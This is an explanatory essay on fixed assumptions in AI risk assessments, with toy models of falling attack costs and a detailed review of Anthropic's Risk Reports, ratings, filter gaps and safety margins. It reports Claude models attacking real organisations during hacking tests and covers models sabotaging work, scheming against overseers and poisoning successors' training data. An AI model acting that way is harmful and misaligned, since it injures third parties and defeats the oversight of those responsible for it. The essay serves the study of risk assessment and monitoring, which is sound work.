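# Fixed assumptions in AI risk assessments and what they do to estimates of later risk

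## What it means to hold assumptions fixed in a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause or help cause some harm, and how bad that harm would be. Developers assess a model before they release it, researchers and governments assess the technology as a whole, and security teams assess what attackers do with it. Each estimate depends on inputs such as what the model can do, what it costs to run, who might misuse it, and what obstacles they face. These inputs change from month to month, but assessors usually take each one at its value on a single date and compute the risk from that, even when they know that people will rely on the result a year or two later. This practice has no established name, but it can be described as a "fixed-assumption convention". Most documents that follow it never state it as a rule.

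Google's January 2025 study of how hackers use its chatbot Gemini is a small example of how a fixed assumption can go out of date. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries were misusing the chatbot, but without finding novel techniques or vulnerabilities. On 5 November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) published an update. Its analysts wrote that, within the past year, adversaries had gone beyond productivity gains and begun to deploy new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while they run. A security officer still relying on the January finding in November would have misjudged what attackers were doing. However, in its later report on the last months of 2025, the group had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations gain "breakthrough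 capabilities" that fundamentally alter the threat landscape.

### The vocabulary of AI risk assessment

A threat model is a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what resources. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sketch a short one. Moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They use AI to collect email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. (In cybersecurity the phrase has an older sense, which covers threats to a computer system. In AI risk work it often means threats from one.)

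The baseline is the situation without the model, and uplift is how much the model improves an actor's chance of causing harm compared with that baseline. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group only, say, the internet, and setting both the same task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an uplift study. Assessors have to choose what counts as "without the model". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four candidates: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system as having no baseline, because they could not happen without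 the AI.

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk already posed by other available systems. If a ransomware gang could do the same damage with another developer's chatbot, the new model's marginal risk is close to zero, but its absolute risk is unchanged. Williams and colleagues point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence from which to estimate their total probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that reporting marginal risk as a percentage can mislead, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

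A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards will be needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. How dangerous a given level of skill is depends on what equipment costs and how good the defences are. Whoever writes the threshold treats these conditions as fixed at that year's state, usually without saying so.

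A projection describes what would follow if certain conditions held, while a forecast describes what its author expects to happen. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities and with the OECD on scenarios, which range from stagnation to acceleration. A risk estimate with fixed inputs is a projection of the risk if prices, attackers and defences stay as they are. Readers tend to remember the estimated risk but not these conditions.

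### Five inputs that assessors freeze

The broadest way to hold assumptions fixed is to fix the date, because this fixes everything else too. The assessor describes models, safeguards and threats as they stood on one day, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do with their coverage date. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models are snapshots of this sort, which consider one likely attack path against one assumed set of defences. They doubt that a single representative attack can cover the risks of even one year, let alone several.

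An assessor can also hold narrower inputs fixed. One is a price, such as the cost of running a model long enough to finish a task. Anthropic's cost test for automated AI research depends on a figure like that. Another is the comparison baseline, as when an assessor measures every new model against the tools of 2023. A third is the attacker's means, which covers budget, skill, hardware and number of attempts. This assumption matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can run or modify them and nobody can recall them, so the assumption has to stay true for as long as copies exist. A fourth is the strength of defences, from software patches to filters that block dangerous requests.

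These assumptions overlap. A tenfold fall in the price of an attack helps a gang about as much as a tenfold rise in its budget, so an analyst who corrects for both counts the same change twice. Some changes also have nothing to do with AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the possibility that the non-AI steps of an attack become easier, which would raise the risk from an unchanged model.

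### Which way the error runs

Whether a fixed assumption makes an estimate too high or too low depends on how the real value changes and how risk responds to that change. When attacks require fewer resources, more people can carry them out and each can try more often. In Ziosi and colleagues' ransomware example, AI reduces the expertise and time needed at each step, which raises both the frequency of attacks and their success rate. An estimate that still uses last year's resource requirements is then too low. An estimate is also too high if defences have improved but it still assumes the old ones.

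Sometimes risk barely changes when an input changes, so holding that input fixed does little damage to the estimate. For example, a would-be poisoner who has no laboratory gains nothing from a cheaper chatbot. Nobody can say with much confidence how common such cases are. Bengio and colleagues judge it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons.

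Whether a comparison baseline overstates or understates risk depends on the question. Comparing a new model with the tools of 2023 attributes to it everything that has become possible since, including what rival models already offer. This overstates the risk its release adds today, but it is the right comparison for measuring how far total risk has risen since 2023. If the baseline is instead updated to the best available rival, each model's added risk can look acceptable while the total becomes unacceptable, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains.

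### A toy model of falling attack costs

A small calculation gives a feel for the sizes involved. All its numbers are illustrative, and no measurement stands behind them.

Suppose the full cost of some attack falls tenfold each year. Suppose also that the hazard, meaning the expected number of successful attacks per year, rises with the square root of the fall in cost. A hundredfold fall in cost then gives ten times the hazard. If the hazard today is h₀, after t years it is

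h(t) = h₀ × 10^(t/2).

Adding this up over T years gives the accumulated hazard:

H(T) = h₀ × (10^(T/2) − 1) / (½ ln 10).

An assessor who freezes the cost at today's value gets h₀ × T instead. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the frozen estimate falls short:

R(T) = (10^(T/2) − 1) / (1.151 × T).

With a starting hazard of one successful attack per hundred years, the figures are these.

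| Period | Expected attacks, cost frozen | Expected attacks, cost falling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.005 | 0.007 | 1.35 |
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.078 | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 0.03 | 0.27 | 8.9 |

Put as the chance of at least one successful attack within three years, that is about 23% where the frozen estimate gives 3%.

The first row is the best argument for the convention. An error of 35% is probably smaller than the uncertainty in most expert estimates of rare events, so an assessor who starts afresh every six months loses little by holding the cost fixed. Jackson and colleagues consider it technically feasible to build change over time into a risk model, with defenders who respond to attackers, but each addition brings more parameters to guess. The other option they describe is to keep the model static and renew it often. The experts at the workshop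 behind their paper worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

In the toy model, the hazard grows by a factor of √10, about 3.16, each year if defences stay fixed. To cancel that growth, defenders would have to cut attackers' chance of success each year to 1/3.16 of its previous value, a reduction of about 68%. After two years they would be stopping 90% of the attacks that would once have succeeded, and after three years 97%. The frozen estimate is right only at that pace. If defenders manage a 50% cut each year, the accumulated hazard over two years is still 1.6 times the frozen figure. At 80% a year, it is about two-thirds of the frozen figure, so the frozen estimate is too high. A single 68% cut on the first day, with no further improvement, makes the frozen estimate too high over one year but too low by a factor of 2.8 over three.

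An assessor who holds both costs and defences fixed is in effect assuming that changes in the two will cancel out. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, so this assumption could make the estimate of later risk too high or too low.

These results depend heavily on the square root, which is a guess. If the hazard rose in full proportion to the fall in cost, the two-year ratio would be about 21 instead of 3.9, and defenders would need to cut attackers' success by 90% a year to break even. With a fourth root, the ratio would be 1.9 and the break-even cut would be 44% a year. The tenfold fall is also doubtful, because the model applies it to the whole cost of the attack, while published price declines mostly concern running AI models. If computing makes up half of what an attack costs, even free computing only halves the total,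 and the hazard in the toy model rises by a factor of 1.4 at most. The model also puts no ceiling on the hazard, although real criminals run out of victims and recruits. For that reason alone, the three-year figure deserves less trust than the six-month one.

### Stale assessments and wrong ones

An assessment that was correct when it was made can be wrong a year later because conditions have changed. From outside, this looks the same as an assessment that was wrong from the start because the assessors tested badly or overlooked a kind of attack. Redoing the work using only what was true on the original date shows which happened. If a careful second team would have reached the same answer, the original assessment had become outdated.

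Google's January 2025 finding looks out of date. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote later that year that attackers had used Gemini mostly for productivity gains until the finding was published. Google is vouching for its own earlier work here, and outsiders can do little to check what its analysts missed in January. If somebody was already building the new malware then, the finding was also partly wrong.

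It is harder to tell whether a test of a model's capabilities was inadequate when it was run or became outdated later. Ziosi and colleagues describe evaluations in which testers give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker supporting software than its later users might have. If the model proves more capable with better software, the test was inadequate if that software already existed, but outdated if it was written afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses both problems with a safety margin, which must allow for improvements after the assessment and for testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability.

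An assumption that has gone out of date usually needs a different remedy from one that was wrong from the start. If an assumption may go out of date, it needs an expiry date or an event that triggers a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an audit's conclusions count only while their assumptions hold, with time limits or automatic downgrading after a material change. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally preferred triggers to a fixed calendar alone. The paper's examples of triggers are the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, and a new evaluation result. It also proposes recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so that those who maintain a risk model can see which assumptions new information has overturned. These measures don't fix an assessment that was wrong from the start, because a team that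 repeats a weak test will get another weak result.

Developers have a particular reason to state how long their conclusions should last. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities they would need to scheme against their overseers. The reviewers were concerned that the developer would be actively working to add many of those abilities. They recommended that reviewers obtain a justification for how long such a case remains valid, and that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

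## Anthropic's Risk Reports and their coverage date

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every few months that rates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic names the date each report covers, and the ratings describe the company as it stood on that day.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this policy, each Risk Report covers the risks of Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date, and Anthropic must publish the report within 30 days after that date. The report covers every model that was publicly available on the coverage date. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. (A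 model is misaligned when it acts in ways that its developers would object to if they fully understood what it was doing.) Anthropic may add more recent information but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete.

A new report is due every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use poses misalignment or automation risks well beyond those it has analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

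Anthropic introduced the coverage date in this version of the policy. Anthropic says it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, and to stay applicable for several months. It says that without a cut-off, staff would have to add very recent changes at short notice. The first report under the rule used the longest gap allowed between the coverage date and publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives 14 August 2026 as the publication date and 15 July as the end of the period covered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems "like quite a while".

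If Anthropic takes 30 days to publish a report and replaces it six months later, someone reading it just before the replacement relies on a description seven months old. In the toy model of falling attack costs, an estimate frozen for six months is too low by a factor of 1.35. Adding a month's delay before those six months raises the factor to about 1.5, and by the last day the hazard is nearly twice its value on the coverage date. The rates are invented, but they suggest that the 30-day delay matters less than how long the report then goes without being replaced.

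### Whether the reports estimate later risk

Each threat section of a Risk Report has a passage headed "Looking forward", which the policy defines as Anthropic's plans for continuing to monitor and mitigate the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* follows that definition. Its summary table has entries for sabotage by AI models and for automated research that describe future work without estimating how large either risk will be in six months. On sabotage, Anthropic hopes to improve its assessments and safeguards as models get better at subverting them. On automated research, it hopes to develop new tests, especially as the current ones "saturate", meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to register further progress.

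Section 2.17 of Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, titled "Considerations outside the scope of this section", describes what the report's misalignment assessment leaves out. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear there that the assessment covers misalignment risks only from present models, including Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use. The assessment also covers how misalignment in a present model could make a future model misaligned.

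Anthropic estimates some later harm, since much of the harm it worries about would be delayed. For example, a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training data, and the damage might appear a year later. The estimate excludes harm that next year's models might cause independently of today's models.

Anthropic also considers future improvements when it assesses its defences. Its *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an off-cycle analysis from April, considers whether that model could poison its successors' training data. One reason Anthropic gives for doubting this is that the tampering would have to survive later data reviews and audits, which it expects to be stronger than today's. It classes this as a weak mitigating factor. Counting future safeguards but not future models makes some sense, because a finished model gains no new abilities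 from training while the company's defences can keep improving. But the poisoned successor would probably be more capable than the model that poisoned it, and its ability to hide would depend on skills that nobody has measured yet.

Anthropic's first attempt at such a report, a pilot from October 2025, was meant to apply further into the future. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. By April 2026 the company was more cautious. It wrote that alignment depends heavily on the details of a model's final training, so the assessment "does not trivially extend" even to similar later models.

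In a short section of the April update called "Extrapolating to future models", Anthropic wrote that if it built a much more capable model with the same observed tendencies as Mythos Preview, it would probably assess a higher level of risk. This conditional projection gives the direction of the change in risk but not its size or date. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic revised it to clarify that the section covered only risks from failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

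### The ratings since October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage very low, but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The pilot had no formal coverage date. Anthropic (2025) described it as a review of risk as of early summer, based largely on evidence up to 20 August, and published it on 28 October. The main evidence was therefore almost ten weeks old on publication, more than double the age the present rule allows.

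The February 2026 report, the first under the third version of the policy, rated the risk from four threats. It rated sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that Claude would help people with limited resources make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated automated research "very low". Novel chemical and biological weapons got the highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

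Anthropic later renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and it has the longest record.

| Assessment | Main models | Published | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Risk Report | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Off-cycle update | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
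| System card | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Very low |
| Risk Report | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 14 August 2026 | Low |

The June entry reflects a clerical correction, which gives no information about whether the risk had changed. The system card for Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low".

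By April, Anthropic had a significantly more capable model, Mythos Preview, and staff let it work with less supervision than earlier models. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released and thought its own monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, but still judged the overall risk higher. It had also narrowed the threat it was assessing in two ways, both of which should have lowered the rating. In February it counted harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". It also left out dangers from use by outside customers, because only a few of them had access.

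The August change is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main claims would support "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. He adds that one of the claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not be lower anyway. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since a company that failed to notice incidents has good reason to be less certain.

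In the incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. By Anthropic's account, summarised in a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar (2026), the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The February rating was out of date by August because neither the incidents nor the models under assessment existed when Anthropic made it. The June rating of "very low" for Mythos 5 lacked part of the evidence from the start, because at least one incident had already happened without Anthropic knowing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the full record would have changed the June rating, because the August assessment also covered a more capable model.

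The security blog ai.rud.is wrote in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the automated research rating "stays" at "low". The February table has "very low", so the August rating can't be both "low" and unchanged. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the February rating inadequately supported but accepted the conclusion on later evidence.

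### The eleven-month gap in the biological filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where paid contractors give feedback on the models' answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites the August report's figures of about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations on these platforms. A setting meant for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's monitoring systems never received the conversations.

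After finding the problem in April, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations from the whole period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about nine per million conversations, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on one search by the company's own model.

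The February report was wrong about this on the day it appeared. Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its current protections, and according to iXBT it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk at all. The filters had by then been off for about nine months. A second team working in February with the raw transcripts could have found the gap, so this was an error of fact and not a change in conditions. In August Anthropic lowered its opinion of the February verdict. ai.rud.is calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the rating for known weapons, and The Next Web also reported a downgrade. (iXBT links the gap to the change in the misalignment rating, which concerns a different threat.)

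A shorter reporting interval alone would not have solved this. The gap lasted almost twice as long as the longest reporting interval the policy allows, and Anthropic wrote a full Risk Report in the middle of it. Reassessment corrects an assumption only when somebody rechecks it, and in February nobody checked whether the filters covered these platforms. Anthropic concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

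### What happened around 15 July 2026

Several events that bear on the August rating fell within the 30 days between the coverage date and publication.

| Date | Event | Days after coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a similar failure in its own tests | 6 |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its test transcripts | 8 |
| 30 July | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Anthropic models hacked three companies | 15 |
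| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute discloses that Mythos 5 agents targeted real people and organisations during a test | 20 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |

The dates for Anthropic's transcript review and OpenAI's disclosure come from the Casar office's follow-up letter. The dates for the newspaper report and the British disclosure come from an earlier letter by that office.

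Anthropic's earliest incident happened well before the coverage date, but the company began the review that found it only afterwards. The coverage date determines which models and actions a report must describe, but Anthropic can still use what it learns about them later. This mattered in August because, if the company had used only what it knew on 15 July, its main claims might well have led to another "very low" estimate.

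The policy works less well for changes after the coverage date. Anthropic may include them, but readers can't assume that nothing changed just because a report mentions no changes. A report published four weeks later can omit both a new safeguard and a newly discovered weakness.

Outside review adds a further delay. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

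### Frequent renewal as a defence

Anthropic has a reasonable case for assessing risk as it stands and then reassessing it soon. The August report ran to 186 pages, and a report that had to track every change until publication might never be finished. Working faster also caused problems under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. In 2024 the company lengthened its main testing cycle from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of comprehensive testing and better methods.

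Off-cycle updates are meant to cover changes in risk between scheduled reports. Much of the change in risk from AI models comes when a company starts to use a new model, so the risk doesn't rise smoothly like the hazard in the toy model. The February report named Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos Preview overtook it about six weeks later. Anthropic judged the difference between the two to be larger than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to the argument that a new model will probably behave like the last one. A reader who had only the February report would not have learned this until August. With the April update and the June system card, Anthropic published four assessments of misalignment risk in under six months, so updates on that threat kept pace with releases fairly well.

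However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable" and so requires an update. For internal models, the 30 days run from that decision, not from the day staff begin to use the model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* (2026) argues that the company missed its own deadline for analysing Mythos Preview. Anthropic refined the rules for off-cycle updates in May.

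The most original part of the defence is that Anthropic can promise to make its assumption about safeguards true, because it runs them itself. Assessors usually have no power over the defences they hold fixed. Under the policy, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The policy also says the company should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The assumption about the next few months therefore becomes a commitment that employees and outside reviewers can hold the company to.

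Anthropic also keeps this commitment if it departs from the description and reports having done so. It will generally report the departure in the next Risk Report, which may be up to six months away. By then the old description has already misled anyone who relied on it. When the policy was new, Mowshowitz objected more generally in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, although it must publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

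A promise to report deviations also covers only the deviations that the company notices. Anthropic's description of its biological filters was already false when the company wrote it, and the fault that disabled the filters had also disabled the logs. The company then has to decide what to publish. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the honesty of the August report. According to iXBT, the review called the report mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and printed it.

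Even a perfectly kept promise would hold only one input steady, because attackers could still become better equipped and models more capable. Anthropic wrote in April that keeping risks low requires faster progress on safeguards, and that maintaining them as capabilities grow "is not enough". By that reasoning, a reader can't infer that the risk is still what a report gave just because every safeguard it described is still in place.

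Updating a risk report depends on tests that can still detect changes in capability. In February, Anthropic was already planning for its tests of automated research to saturate, and by August they had. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A new report can therefore rely on results that would have been the same for a weaker model.

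### The case for adding projections

Mowshowitz wants Risk Reports to say where Anthropic expects risk from future models, which problems need more work, and which are on course to be fine. He mostly accepts Anthropic's choice to leave this out, because the report is already very long and he doesn't want the pursuit of a perfect report to get in the way of a good one. Still, a reader deciding whether to rely on Claude for the next year needs something like this forecast, and Anthropic doesn't provide it in advance by publishing new reports promptly or keeping safeguards in place. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used safety margins to allow for progress between assessments, but the company has since dropped them.

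The available measures give different estimates of how fast the models are improving. Mowshowitz cites an aggregate index of capabilities on which Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which he equates with about a month of progress. He also cites a measure of how far the models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The index suggests a small improvement, while the second measure suggests a large one after a drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. A risk rating extrapolated from these figures would therefore vary greatly with the measure chosen. Alignment matters at least as much as capabilities, and it may shift with each round of training.

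This objection is strong against forecasts with dates but weaker against a conditional projection, which doesn't require anyone to know when the next large step will come. Anthropic could suppose another jump the size of the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, hold its current safeguards and the models' observed tendencies fixed, and publish the resulting rating. The April update already contained most of this projection and lacked only the rating. Some readers would mistake the result for a prediction, and Anthropic had to clarify its April wording within three days. But even those readers would learn how much the "low" rating in August depends on the next model being only a little better than the last.

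## Safety margins for future progress in developers' policies

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning while a model was still some way below the capability threshold of concern, though it later dropped this safety margin. With a margin, the assessor still measures only the current model, but leaves room for whatever the developer might train before the next round of tests. The assessor has to guess how much can change in a few months, which is easier than predicting when a dangerous model will arrive.

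### The sixfold buffer of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set the safety margin in units of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that doubles its computation and finds an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result has raised its effective compute fourfold.

Anthropic wanted to avoid accidentally training a model past a threshold, but thorough tests take a long time and partly trained models are hard to test. The company therefore committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. If a model falls just short of triggering one test, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next test, which it will trigger. Effective compute can then grow by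 another factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model after its main training, so Anthropic also promised to test for such gains every three months. It counted a model as over the threshold if the best techniques known at the time of testing could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the model's training cost. This allowance didn't cover methods invented after the test.

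The weak point was the link between the sixfold figure and the tests. To check whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic chose this 50% threshold to implement the buffer, but offered no calculation to show that a model at the threshold was a sixfold scale-up away from danger, rather than a twofold or fiftyfold one.

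### From a number to an argument

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the sixfold figure and the 1% share. It kept the fourfold rise, which had always set the interval between tests, not the margin. Under that month's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully tested. A model met this description if effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. If neither condition applied, staff didn't have to test the model further unless the executive responsible for the policy asked them to.

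In a full assessment, staff had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic included some headroom in case somebody stole the model in the following months or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products. Staff also made informal forecasts of how far such techniques might improve and how the model would score in the next round of the same tests. If they could not make the argument, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

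Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included these rules, but Anthropic replaced them with Risk Reports when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below a threshold | Sixfold in effective compute | "Sufficiently far" below, without a figure | None required |
| When to reassess | After a fourfold rise, and every three months | After a fourfold rise or six months of improvements | Every three to six months, plus off-cycle updates |
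| Effort to draw out abilities | Techniques costing under 1% of training | What a realistic attacker could manage | No fixed standard |
| Estimates of later progress | Internal forecasts before each training run | Informal forecasts up to the next round of tests | None required |

In February 2026, Anthropic also stopped requiring its staff to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. They now discuss in a Risk Report whether Anthropic has crossed one.

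### How long a margin lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a margin of size m lasts

t = ln m / ln g years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. If it grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A fourfold rise then takes about six months (ln 4 ÷ ln 15 years), and a sixfold rise takes about eight. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold, and the same rises take about five and six months.

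Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an improvement of 2.8 times a year, close to the usual figure of three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The paper measures performance by how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to the skills that worry risk assessors.

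Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, proposed a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. This rate may not apply to the most advanced developer's next model, because a developer catching up can learn from its rivals' methods and train on their models' output. The estimate is therefore better treated here as an extreme case.

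Anthropic gives a lower figure in its current policy, as an illustration, not an estimate. In its example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. The last column of this table shows the margin an assessor would need to cover seven months, the oldest a Risk Report can be under the policy.

| Growth per year (computation × algorithms) | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a sixfold rise | Margin needed for seven months |
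|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3.6 |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 4.9 |
| 5 × 6 = 30 | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 |
| 5 × 60 = 300 | 2.9 months | 3.8 months | 28 |

The disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress has only a moderate effect within the range that Ho and colleagues consider plausible. If computation grows fivefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months at the slow end of their range and 6.6 months at the fast end. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth rate, doubling algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold a year shortens the margin's life by only a fifth.

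The necessary margin also depends heavily on whether effective compute or the calendar triggers the next assessment. If developers test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, faster progress brings the test forward. The margin then has to cover the fourfold rise and any growth during testing, for which Anthropic allowed about a month in 2024. At growth of 15 times a year, that comes to 4 × 15^(1/12), or about 5.0. At 30 times a year it is 5.3, and at 300 it is 6.4. The 2023 buffer would have been big enough, or nearly enough, at every rate in the table. With a fixed seven-month period, the necessary margin ranges from 3.6 to 28. Anthropic's move to regular reports therefore made the right margin harder to calculate, although its off-cycle updates partly make up for this.

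The calculation uses average rates of progress, but progress is uneven, so one large training run can use up a margin that should have lasted half a year. Anthropic planned for this in 2023 by promising to test during training as well as after it. The calculation also assumes that developers can measure effective compute, which Anthropic described in 2024 as an open research question.

Improvements after training are probably a bigger problem. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies link to a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The survey expresses the gains from techniques such as tool use and better prompting as the extra training computation needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The gains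 were on particular benchmarks and don't simply multiply together, but one good technique could still use up most of a sixfold buffer without anyone training a new model, and this would not trigger a rule based only on training computation.

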